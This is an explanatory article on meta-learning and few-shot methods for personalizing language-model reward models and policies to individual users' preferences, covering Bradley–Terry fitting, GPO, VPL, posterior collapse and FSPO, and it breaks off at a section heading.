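# Few-shot and meta-learning methods for aligning language models to individual preferences

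## Background: treating each user as a learning task

Developers of chat models usually finish training with human comparisons. A person marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the language model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools everyone's comparisons to train a single model for all users. Pooling does little harm when people agree, for instance that a summary should not invent facts, but it causes problems when they disagree about how long, technical or frank an answer should be.

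Few-shot and meta-learning methods record which user made each comparison. They treat each user as a separate small learning problem and train one model across many such problems, so that it can predict a new user's other preferences from a few comparisons. "Few-shot" refers to those few comparisons, and "meta-learning" refers to the training across many problems, also called learning to learn.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

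A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A reward model is trained on such comparisons to take a prompt and one response and output a number $r(x,y)$ that is higher for better responses. Developers commonly build one by giving a language model a new output layer that produces a single number instead of a next word, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

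Scores and choices are linked by a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen; a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training fits the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ summed over all comparisons. Only the gap enters the formula, so rewards of 100 and 50 give the same probability as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference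 Learning* (2024). The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale, so raw scores can't be compared directly between users.

In RLHF the reward model then stands in for the human judge. The developers train the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi(y \mid x)$, to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it started as:

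$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets its price. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, does without the separate reward model. The policy that solves the problem above satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone and cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two responses to that prompt. So the quantity

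$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

can serve as an implicit reward and go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. A language model trained this way doubles as its own reward model: a response scores high if the model has become likelier to produce it than the reference model was. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, use this to personalize a language model directly. Much of the other work personalizes a reward model and leaves the writing of responses for a later step.

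### What a pooled model does with disagreement

Take two users, one who likes concise answers and one who likes detailed ones. Both see the same concise response A and detailed response B, and each labels $n$ pairs of this kind, always according to taste. Let $d = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ be the gap that a pooled model assigns. Its loss on these comparisons is

$$n\,\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

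and the derivative with respect to $d$ is $n\,(2\sigma(d) - 1)$. That is zero only when $\sigma(d) = \tfrac12$, which means $d = 0$. The model gives both responses the same score and predicts a coin toss. More data makes $n$ larger, and $n$ multiplies the whole loss without moving its minimum.

Breaking the tie would not help either, because whichever response the model ranks higher, it is right about one user and wrong about the other. Its accuracy on disputed pairs is therefore 50%. If the two users dispute a share $\delta$ of all pairs, no pooled model can exceed an overall accuracy of $1 - \delta/2$, and perfect personalization could raise that limit by at most $\delta/2$. If one group of users is larger, the pooled model predicts that group's preference. For example, if 70% of the labels favor A, the best fit is $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so the model always ranks A higher, which matches the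 70% and is wrong for the other 30%.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices but treats them as noise. Two people with firm and opposite tastes produce the same pooled data as a population of undecided people, so distinguishing these cases requires a record of who made each choice.

Poddar and colleagues measured this with simulated users. Their pooled model, built on GPT-2, scored 49.84% on a dataset that excluded every pair its two users agreed on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained pooled models on the same kind of data with newer language models and got 49.88% and 49.92%. The way the dataset was built more or less guarantees such figures, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how much real people disagree. A toy dataset by Poddar and colleagues is more instructive because it shows how a high average score can hide the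 problem. Two users rank four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but disagreeing about the middle two. The pooled model scored 95% on the full data but only 63% on the disputed pairs. It beat 50% there because the dataset is imbalanced, which lets a pooled model gain by fitting the majority.

### Support sets, query sets and the objective

The direct remedy is to train a separate reward model for each user, but each user provides too little data. A model with many parameters trained on five comparisons will fit those five and get many of the user's other preferences wrong. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this overfitting as the reason to use a different approach. Singh and colleagues point out that each comparison is a binary choice, so $N$ comparisons provide at most $N$ bits and can distinguish at most $2^N$ reward functions. Four comparisons can therefore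 distinguish at most sixteen kinds of user, and anything else a model predicts about a person has to come from what it learned about other people.

Meta-learning organizes that borrowing. It assumes that users come from some distribution $P(u)$, and it counts each user as one task. For every user in the training data, the researchers split the comparisons into a support set $S_u$, from which the model adapts, and a query set $Q_u$, on which they judge the result. Write $r_\theta(x,y \mid S_u)$ for the score that a model with shared parameters $\theta$ gives after it has adapted to $S_u$. The general objective is then

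$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(u)}\, \mathbb{E}_{S_u, Q_u} \left[ \frac{1}{|Q_u|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in Q_u} -\log \sigma\Big( r_\theta(x,y^+ \mid S_u) - r_\theta(x,y^- \mid S_u) \Big) \right]$$

Training uses two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the model to one user's support set. The outer loop measures the adapted model's loss on that user's query set and updates $\theta$ to reduce this loss, averaged over many users. Beyond what RLHF already requires, the data only needs an identifier for the person who made each comparison. Some methods replace the logistic loss with a related one, as FSPO does, or give some users more weight, but methods differ most in how the score depends on $S_u$.

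The query set must contain comparisons that are absent from the support set, because otherwise the loss would reward memorization. A model that reads the examples could copy their labels. A model that adapts by gradient steps could fit four comparisons from almost any starting point, so the outer loop could not distinguish good starting points from bad ones. Memorizing the support set does not reduce the loss on held-out comparisons, so the model has to learn something from it that also applies to the user's other choices.

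A model can lower its query loss under this objective by ignoring $S_u$ and learning what most people like. If users rarely disagree, this is nearly the best it can do. A high score after meta-training therefore does not prove that the model has personalized, so it must be checked against a pooled model's score on the same comparisons.

Evaluation data needs to be split by user as well as by comparison. Seen users contributed training data. Unseen users, as Cai and colleagues define them, contributed none and supply only a few comparisons at test time. Accuracy on seen users shows whether the model can predict new choices by people it already has data on, while accuracy on unseen users shows whether it can learn the preferences of new users, who would be most of the people using a deployed assistant.

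### Three ways to adapt

The most direct way to use a support set is to put it in the model's input. In this approach, called in-context adaptation, the model receives the user's earlier comparisons together with the new prompt. Any inference about the user happens in the attention layers, while the weights stay fixed. If the model has been trained with the outer loop described above, researchers also call this black-box meta-learning, because no part of the network is designed specifically for adapting. Two lines of work from 2021, MetaICL and in-context tuning, applied this idea to language models by fine-tuning them on many tasks, each presented as a few solved examples followed by a new case. The drawback is that the examples take up room in the input each time the model scores a response.

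A model can also compress the support set into a hidden user variable, a short vector $z$ that represents the person's taste. A separate encoder network takes the comparisons and outputs $z$, or a probability distribution over $z$ to represent uncertainty. The reward model then computes $r(x,y,z)$. A forerunner of this approach is neural processes, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced in 2018 to predict a whole function from a few of its points. Here the function is one person's reward. Scoring takes little compute because the encoder needs to run only once per support set, but all the model's information about the user must pass through $z$, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this loses fine detail.

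Gradient-based adaptation updates the model's weights with one or a few gradient steps on the user's support set and keeps the result as that user's personal version. The best-known form is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML trains the starting weights so that the model performs well after only those few steps. Changing all the weights of a large model for each user would be slow and would risk overfitting, so personalization methods that use gradient steps tend to adjust only a small set of parameters. For example, Cai and colleagues model each user's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared scoring functions and adapt only the weights of that combination.

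All of these mechanisms can be used without meta-learning. Anyone can paste a user's comparisons into the prompt of an ordinary chat model, and the text may be identical to what a meta-trained model would receive. The difference is that the outer loop has trained the meta-trained model, over many users, to predict each person's held-out choices from their support set. A model under plain few-shot prompting has had no such training and relies on whatever general ability to continue a pattern it picked up earlier. Similarly, ordinary fine-tuning on one user's data starts from weights that were not optimized for quick adaptation. However, meta-training requires comparisons from many identifiable users, and the acquired skill is not guaranteed to carry over to people unlike them.

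### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature. Two contain the judgments of real people and two contain simulated users.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, some of them about personal values or controversial subjects, and to score the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. Experiments on reward models convert these scores into comparisons. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two of them seldom judged the same pair of responses, so the data cannot show directly how often they would have disagreed.

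For the Reddit TLDR dataset, hired labelers working for Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Later work treats each labeler as a user and keeps the 40 who labeled at least 50 pairs. These are real people, but the OpenAI researchers had trained them to apply a common standard, with detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. It is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement reflects taste rather than noise.

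For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong models of the time, and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a weighted sum of those ten scores with randomly drawn weights, so experimenters can create as many users as they like. Zollo and colleagues offer these users as a demanding test environment and do not claim that they closely resemble people.

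UF-P, by Poddar and colleagues, builds on UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated separately on several qualities. Each simulated user always prefers the response rated higher on one quality. UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 adds one for instruction following and one for truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree. They liken the support set to a short survey of two to eight questions.

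The number of comparisons per user varies greatly. The table gives the set-ups from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) for the first three datasets and from Wang and colleagues for UF-P.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons per user in training | Support set at test time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 seen, 643 unseen, real | 3.8 on average | 3.9 on average | Bose and colleagues |
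| Reddit TLDR | 20 seen, 20 unseen, real | 100 or 150 | 50 | Bose and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 seen, 1,000 unseen, simulated | 45 | 9 | Bose and colleagues |
| UF-P-2 | 2, simulated, none unseen | about 3,760 | 4 | Wang and colleagues |
| UF-P-4 | 4, simulated, none unseen | about 3,940 | 4 | Wang and colleagues |

The difficulty of a dataset depends on how the task is set up, so accuracies from different papers are comparable only when the set-ups match. For PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues paired each simulated user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and a pooled model got 86% to 93% of the comparisons right, depending on how varied they made the users. In Wang and colleagues' version, with 100 training users, 20 unseen users and four support comparisons, pooled models scored between 48% and 50%. PersonalLLM and Reddit TLDR are still in use; *PerSPL* (October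 2026) reports results on both.

UF-P-2 is the oddest of the four as a test of learning about new users, because the same two users appear in training and testing. They disagree on every remaining pair, so one comparison is in principle enough to tell which of them is answering. After that, accuracy depends on how well the model can judge helpfulness and honesty in unseen text.

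## Group preference optimization and variational preference learning: a separate module reads the examples

Group preference optimization (GPO, 2023) and variational preference learning (VPL, 2024) are early methods for adapting to a person from a few examples, and papers on later methods, including FSPO, use both as baselines. Both methods add a small network alongside the language model. This network takes a user's examples as input and changes how the system scores new responses. GPO's network processes the examples together with each new response, while VPL's condenses them into a vector that a reward model uses.

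### How GPO predicts a group's answers

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) aims to predict how a new group will answer opinion surveys from its answers to a few other questions. A group can be a demographic group, a country or a single person, and each group counts as one task.

The base language model takes a question joined to one of its answer options and produces a vector for every token, or word fragment. Zhao and colleagues average these vectors into one embedding $e$. The base model's weights never change, so they compute each embedding once and store it. They then pair $e$ with a score $s$, the share of the group that chose this option. Each pair $(e,s)$ is a context point, and a group's context points form its support set. GPO's examples in these experiments are therefore scores for single answers, whereas most later methods use comparisons between two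 responses.

A separate six-layer transformer predicts the missing scores. Each context point enters it as one token, $[e;s]$. Each target, meaning an option whose score is missing, enters as $[e;0]$, with zero as a placeholder.

Most transformers receive positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the sequence. Zhao and colleagues removed them because a set of survey answers has no meaningful order. A person's opinions are the same whether they answer a question about taxes before or after one about guns, so the prediction should be the same too. Fifteen examples can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders, and a model with positional encodings would have to learn from data that they are all equivalent. Without positional encodings, the transformer could not match a score to its option if the two were separate tokens, so each option shares a token with its score.

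An attention mask lets context points attend to one another and lets each target attend to the context points but not to other targets. The prediction for one question therefore doesn't depend on the other target questions. Zhao and colleagues compared this design with a standard transformer that has positional encodings and predicts the targets one after another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPO scored slightly higher on all three divisions of the groups, with 0.80, 0.82 and 0.80 against the standard transformer's 0.78, 0.78 and 0.77.

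For each training step, the researchers pick a group at random, split its data into a support set $S_g$ of random size and a query set $Q_g$, and adjust the transformer's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\sum_{(e,s)\,\in\, Q_g} \log p_\theta(s \mid e,\, S_g)\Big]$$

This is the meta-learning objective, but with scores instead of comparisons. A final normalization step makes the predicted scores for each question sum to 1. The transformer adapts to a new group by taking that group's answered questions as context, with no change to its weights.

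### Three tests on opinion surveys

The first experiment used OpinionQA, a collection of questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans. It covered 22 demographic groups, such as Hindus, Republicans and people with incomes under \$30,000, and 500 questions on which such groups often disagree. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the others. They measured success by an alignment score. For a question whose $N$ options run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all" for example, the score is

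$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which one would have to move the predicted answers to turn them into the real ones. On a four-option question, a prediction that puts everybody one step off scores $1 - \tfrac13 = 0.67$.

With Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, as the base and 15 examples per group, GPO scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95 as the share of groups used for training rose. Across two base models and all three divisions of the groups, it beat the runner-up by an average of 7.1%. The runner-up was the base model fine-tuned across the training groups to answer from a prompt containing examples. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each group did worse, as did training a separate reward model for each group. Zhao and colleagues suspect the reward models overfitted. Plain few-shot prompting scored below the same model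 with no examples.

The second experiment used 2,554 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with answers from people in 14 countries. The answer options mostly have no natural order, so the score used a different distance, which measures how far two distributions differ without counting steps between options. GPO beat the next-best method by 8.4%. Fine-tuning the language model to read examples took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO.

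The experiment closest to personalization tested GPO on individuals. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 participants from each of 15 OpinionQA surveys, one per topic. They used 30 answers from each person, 12 as the support set and 18 as the query set. They trained on 40% of the people and tested on the remaining 60%, counting a prediction as correct if the highest-scoring option was the one the person had chosen. GPO was consistently more accurate than the baselines across the 15 topics.

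The comparison lacks a pooled model that learns how the training groups answered, without using the new group's examples. Such a model could have done well, because all the groups answered the same questions, and Zhao and colleagues describe dividing the groups, not the questions, between training and testing. For a new country, GPO could score fairly well by predicting something close to the average answer of its training countries, while a model fine-tuned on one group alone has no such average to use. GPO does use the examples to some extent, since its score for Nigeria improved with fewer than ten of them, and examples would not improve an average over other countries. But the experiments don't show how much of its lead comes from adapting to the group.

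Another result shows a drawback of keeping the module separate. When Zhao and colleagues added a description of the group to GPO's input, the score fell in all three divisions, from 0.95 to 0.93 in the best case. They suspect that the small transformer, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge to connect a label such as "Hindu" or "college graduate" with likely opinions. It can only use the patterns among answers that it found in training.

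### From survey answers to open-ended text

A survey question has a few short answers fixed in advance, whereas a chat model can respond to a request in countless ways. Users may care about differences in tone, length or structure. Survey answers also record a different kind of preference. People's opinions on immigration or health care may not help much in predicting how they would like an assistant to explain a tax form.

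GPO also produces scores rather than text, so steering a chat model requires a further step. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which the support set would contain comparisons and the transformer would learn to predict which of two responses the group prefers. The base model would then write several responses to a new prompt, GPO would compare every pair (120 pairs for 16 responses), and the system would return the response that wins most often. This procedure can only choose among the responses the base model writes, so if all 16 are long, a user who likes short answers gets a long one. GPO could instead serve as the reward model for reinforcement learning. The paper tests neither option and leaves longer responses to future work.

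### VPL: a distribution over a hidden user vector

Poddar and colleagues worked with comparisons between responses and made the reward depend on a hidden user vector, as $r(x,y,z)$. If $z$ were known, the Bradley–Terry formula would apply as before. Since nobody observes it, the probability of a user's whole set of comparisons $D_u$ is an average over all the values that $z$ might have:

$$\log p(D_u) = \log \int p(z) \prod_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_u} \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\, dz$$

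Here $p(z)$ is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any of the user's choices, usually a standard normal. This integral has no closed-form solution when $r$ is a neural network and $z$ has hundreds of dimensions. Poddar and colleagues therefore train an encoder $q_\psi(z \mid D_u)$ that outputs a distribution over the vectors that could explain the user's comparisons.

Multiplying and dividing by $q_\psi$ inside the integral turns it into an average under the encoder's distribution. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives a lower bound:

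$$\log p(D_u) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D_u} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to raise this bound. The expectation is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, computed with a $z$ drawn from the encoder, and it grows when $z$ carries information that helps predict the user's choices. The divergence penalizes that information because it grows as the encoder's output for this user moves away from the prior that all users share. In practice, one multiplies the divergence by a weight $\lambda$.

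The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $v_k$ for each coordinate of $z$. With a standard normal prior, the charge then has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_k \big(\mu_k^2 + v_k - 1 - \log v_k\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero only if every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, in which case the encoder gives the same output for everyone.

In the encoder for language tasks, a frozen language model embeds each prompt with its response, and a two-layer network merges the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses into one vector per comparison. An attention layer combines these vectors into the means and variances of $z$, which has 512 or 1,024 dimensions depending on the language model. The reward model scores a new response by joining the response's embedding to a sampled $z$ and passing both through another small network. Poddar and colleagues found that the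 encoder learned well only when each training comparison appeared several times, paired with different support sets from the same user.

The scale of the learned rewards is arbitrary, and the model gave some values of $z$ much larger rewards than others, which disrupted later policy training. Variational preference learning therefore replaces the raw reward with the average probability that an item beats a sample of alternatives, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user.

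### How simple the simulated users were

Part of the evidence for VPL comes from simulated robot tasks, in which a user might prefer one of two places for a box or one of ten goals in a maze. Poddar and colleagues trained policies that took $z$ as an input and acted on the inferred preference. In one extended test, 100 simulated users each ranked five places in a home for a bowl. The language experiments had far fewer users and measured only the reward model's accuracy, without generating personalized text.

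| Dataset and language model | Simulated users | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs, GPT-2 | 2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-2, Llama-2-7B | 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UF-P-4, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The same users appear in training and in testing, so the encoder only has to recognize one of two or four known types. Poddar and colleagues made this even easier by drawing the support sets from a pool of 100 questions for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama-2-7B. With such a small pool, an encoder could learn which answer to each question goes with which type, without extracting anything more general from the text. They acknowledge that relying on a fixed set of survey questions is a limitation, and they created synthetic users because no large dataset of realistic, diverging preferences existed.

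With all four users of UF-P-4, VPL reached 61.5%, a much weaker result than those for two users. To estimate roughly what was achievable, Poddar and colleagues also trained on the honesty user alone, where an ordinary reward model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. VPL's added components therefore do no harm when there is nothing to personalize. The test also suggests that VPL could have scored much higher with four users if it had identified each of them reliably.

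VPL tolerated careless answers. It still beat the pooled model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in the support sets at test time, and longer support sets made it more robust. When they flipped half the labels, which leaves no information in the examples, its accuracy fell to the pooled model's.

### Posterior collapse

If the reward model gives no weight to $z$, the encoder's output does not affect the Bradley–Terry fit. The bound can then be raised only by reducing the divergence penalty, which reaches zero when the encoder gives every user the same distribution. Because $z$ then carries no information about the user, training does not push the reward model to start using it again. The result is a pooled model with an unused input. This failure is called posterior collapse, after the statistical name for the encoder's output. Researchers had long known of it from other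 models of this family. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) describes it in PEARL, an earlier meta-learning method that also infers a hidden task variable, and notes that it can be detected by checking the divergence for each coordinate of that variable.

A collapsed model need not be the best solution under the training objective. If two equally common users disagree on every pair, knowing which one is choosing can improve the log-likelihood by up to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison. With $\lambda = 1$, an encoder that tells them apart incurs a penalty of at least 0.69, but only once per user, so the gain can exceed the penalty after a few comparisons. With a much smaller $\lambda$, the penalty hardly matters. If the model still collapses, training has failed to find the better solution.

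Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this collapse in VPL. They propose two causes. First, the encoder's output is unstable early in training because a few noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress, so the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and response, from which it can already predict many choices without $z$. In their collapsed runs, the encoder's means carried some signal at first and then drifted to zero.

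To diagnose the problem, they swap the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison in a user's support set, creating an imaginary user with the opposite taste. The means of $z$ roughly change sign in a working model, but a collapsed model's encoder gives nearly the same output for both users. They also count active units, the coordinates of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably from one support set to another. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either of two sizes of Llama 3 at three values of $\lambda$ between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. With the smaller model, its accuracy was 57.0%, against 57.1% for a pooled model.

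However, active units don't guarantee that $z$ helps the reward model. On UF-P-2, at the middle value of $\lambda$, 88% of the coordinates were active in the smaller model, yet VPL scored 62.4%, almost the same as the pooled model's 62.3%.

To prevent collapse, Kim and Kim add a training loss that pushes the means for the original and the swapped support set in opposite directions. They also use a more flexible distribution for $z$ and a reward model that can adjust how much weight it gives $z$. Together, these changes prevented collapse in all their settings and raised accuracy on UF-P-4 to about 62%, though accuracy on UF-P-2 rose by only about one point.

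These figures cannot be compared with the original ones because the datasets and training settings differ. A pooled model cannot exceed 50% on a balanced dataset in which two users disagree on every pair, so Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2, where it scored 62%, must have a different composition. For UltraFeedback-P, the source of VPL's best-known language results, Poddar and colleagues list $\lambda$ as 0.0, a value that Kim and Kim did not try. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty that pushes the encoder to make all users look alike. It also removes the encoder's incentive to keep its distribution wide when there is little evidence about a user, so the spread of $z$ need not reflect real uncertainty, even though the model keeps its variational structure.

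### Neural processes and the value of a question

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a single embedding of the user instead of a distribution. It builds on neural processes, the 2018 forerunner of these encoder methods. The encoder turns each comparison into a vector, averages the vectors, and passes the average through another network to produce the embedding. Because it averages, the encoder accepts any number of comparisons, and their order doesn't matter. The reward model takes the embedding as an extra input, and training minimizes the loss on held-out comparisons from the same user, with no divergence term.

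In a toy problem with two kinds of user, accuracy rose from 75% with no examples to 80% with one, 88% with three and 97% with ten. On disputed pairs from UltraFeedback's helpfulness and honesty ratings, a pooled model averaged 50% accuracy. With ten examples, the neural process nearly matched reward models trained separately for each kind of user.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the idea to the language model itself. A second network takes the user's comparisons and outputs multipliers for the parameters of Gemma-2B, a small open model. The researchers train both with the DPO loss, so the system can write personalized text without a separate reward model. Neither GPO nor VPL had done this for language. The researchers evaluate the system by the accuracy of its implicit rewards and call the mechanism a prototype.

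The paper's analysis of what one comparison can reveal applies to every method of this kind. Imagine two equally large groups, one that always picks the more helpful response and one that always picks the more honest. If the two qualities are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the best possible guess about a user's group after one comparison is wrong with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

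To interpret the formula, let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the groups disagree. One such pair reveals the user's group. Without one, a guess is wrong half the time, so the error is $(1-c)/2$ after one pair and $(1-c)^k/2$ after $k$ independently drawn pairs. If the groups disagree on a quarter of all pairs, the error is 37.5% after one comparison, 16% after four and 3% after ten. If they disagree on every pair, as in UF-P-2, the error is zero after one comparison. Datasets that contain only disputed pairs therefore make learning about a user look far easier than it would be with ordinary prompts.

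Pairs on which the groups agree also weaken training. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained versions of their model on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs were disputed, and tested them all on disputed pairs. The 50% version did markedly worse than the other two. Accuracy also fell in every version as the number of undisputed pairs in the support set rose.

Choosing the questions carefully therefore helps, and VPL's encoder offers a way to do it because it outputs a distribution that narrows as evidence grows. Poddar and colleagues sample many candidate sets of questions. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight) and calculate how much information the answers are expected to give about $z$. They keep the most informative set. In the Pets data, asking about dogs and cats identifies the user at once, while asking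 about birds and rabbits is useless because both users prefer birds. The search runs once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions, whatever their earlier answers.

In simulated control tasks, this matched the performance of random selection with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the technique could transfer to language models but did not test it there. They set $\lambda = 0$ for UltraFeedback-P, which would be an obstacle because selection depends on a meaningful spread in $z$. In the control tasks, they varied $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 during training.

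### Adapting during the interaction

GPO and VPL get their examples before they start to serve the user. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, proposed collecting them along the way. Their Preference Pretrained Transformer offers two responses at each turn, the user picks one, and the system adds the prompt and the choice to the model's input for the next turn. There is no separate module in this case. The researchers train the policy itself with a DPO loss in which its output depends on the history of earlier choices:

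$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x, H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x, H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the history. During training, the histories come from existing data for each group of users. In use, they contain the model's own earlier responses, so the model faces somewhat different histories from those it trained on.

Lau and colleagues tested the idea on a small bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and gets feedback on its choice. The "prompts" were points in a cube, the "responses" were four actions, and each of three groups of users ranked the actions differently. Over 15 turns, the model earned more reward than Personalized Soups, a method that trains one policy per group and blends their weights for each new user. It also outperformed Personalized Soups for a user with a random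 mixture of the three tastes. Its rewards rose with the number of turns, though it did not always do well in the first few. Since a user's ranking of the four actions stays fixed, the model mainly had to work out which of three rankings it faced. The paper reports no experiments with language models and names this as its main limitation.

### One forward pass per user

GPO and VPL both adapt to a new user with a forward pass, in which the network computes its output from the examples without a gradient step. The language model must embed the examples first, but only once if the embeddings are stored. VPL can then represent a user by the means and variances of $z$, about a thousand numbers with GPT-2, and discard the comparisons. GPO keeps the embeddings and processes them again with each batch of targets, which takes little compute for a transformer of its size. If the user makes another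 choice, either system adds it to the support set and runs the module again. Fine-tuning would require an optimizer, a learning rate and a separate set of weights for every user. Zhao and colleagues tested per-person fine-tuning on only one of their 15 survey topics because training about a thousand separate models was impractical.

The saving depends on how well the module learned to adapt during meta-training, because a new user's comparisons change its input but not its weights. If someone's taste differs from everything in the training data, the module may infer the wrong preferences from their examples, and more examples of the same kind may not correct the error. A gradient step, by contrast, can move the model toward choices it failed to predict. The small modules must also learn from preference data what a large language model may already represent about people and their tastes, as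 GPO's trouble with group descriptions suggests.

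## FSPO: how the model is trained to read a user's preferences

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) uses the same language model to interpret a user's preferences and to answer the user, with no separate module. The user's comparisons appear as ordinary text in the prompt, so the model can interpret them using what it already learned about people. Singh and colleagues first posted the method in February 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They start from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open chat model. Such a model can already infer some of a person's preferences from examples in its prompt, and FSPO trains it across many users to do this better.

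Like other meta-learning methods, FSPO needs data in which each comparison has an identifier for its user. The identifier is not in the prompt, so the model has to infer the user's preferences from the examples. A company that collects comparisons could easily record these identifiers, but nobody can reconstruct them later from pooled records.

### One training step

Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats the same few operations until training ends:

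1. Pick a training user $u$, or a small batch of users.
2. Draw a support set $S_u$ from that user's comparisons. The experiments use four or eight.
3. Draw a held-out comparison $(x, y^+, y^-)$ from the rest.
4. Place the support set and the new prompt $x$ in the model's input, and compute the probability that the model gives to each of the two held-out responses.
5. Compute a preference loss from these probabilities and update the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce it.

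Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated user, a family-oriented 30-year-old man from California. For a weekend activity, he prefers taking the kids to the museum over a bar crawl. The held-out question is about a five-day trip to Mexico. One response recommends family-friendly fun on the Riviera Maya, and the other recommends the nightlife of Cancún. Given his museum choice, the update makes the Riviera Maya response more likely and the Cancún response less likely. Another user might have chosen the bar crawl and Cancún. Since the question and both responses would be the same, the model could distinguish the two users only by their support sets.

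A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Step 4 therefore runs the model on each response in turn, with the user's examples in front, and the model never outputs a verdict such as "A" or "B". Running the model this way is the entire inner loop of meta-learning, since no weights change until step 5, which belongs to the outer loop.

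Training draws a new support set each time it returns to a user. Fifty comparisons contain about 537 million different sets of eight, so the model rarely gets the same set twice and gains little by memorizing any one of them. VPL's encoder needed similar variety. Llama encodes the position of every token, so the order of the examples can affect its answer. Varied draws may reduce this effect, but Llama's architecture, unlike GPO's, does not rule it out.

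### Two stages of training

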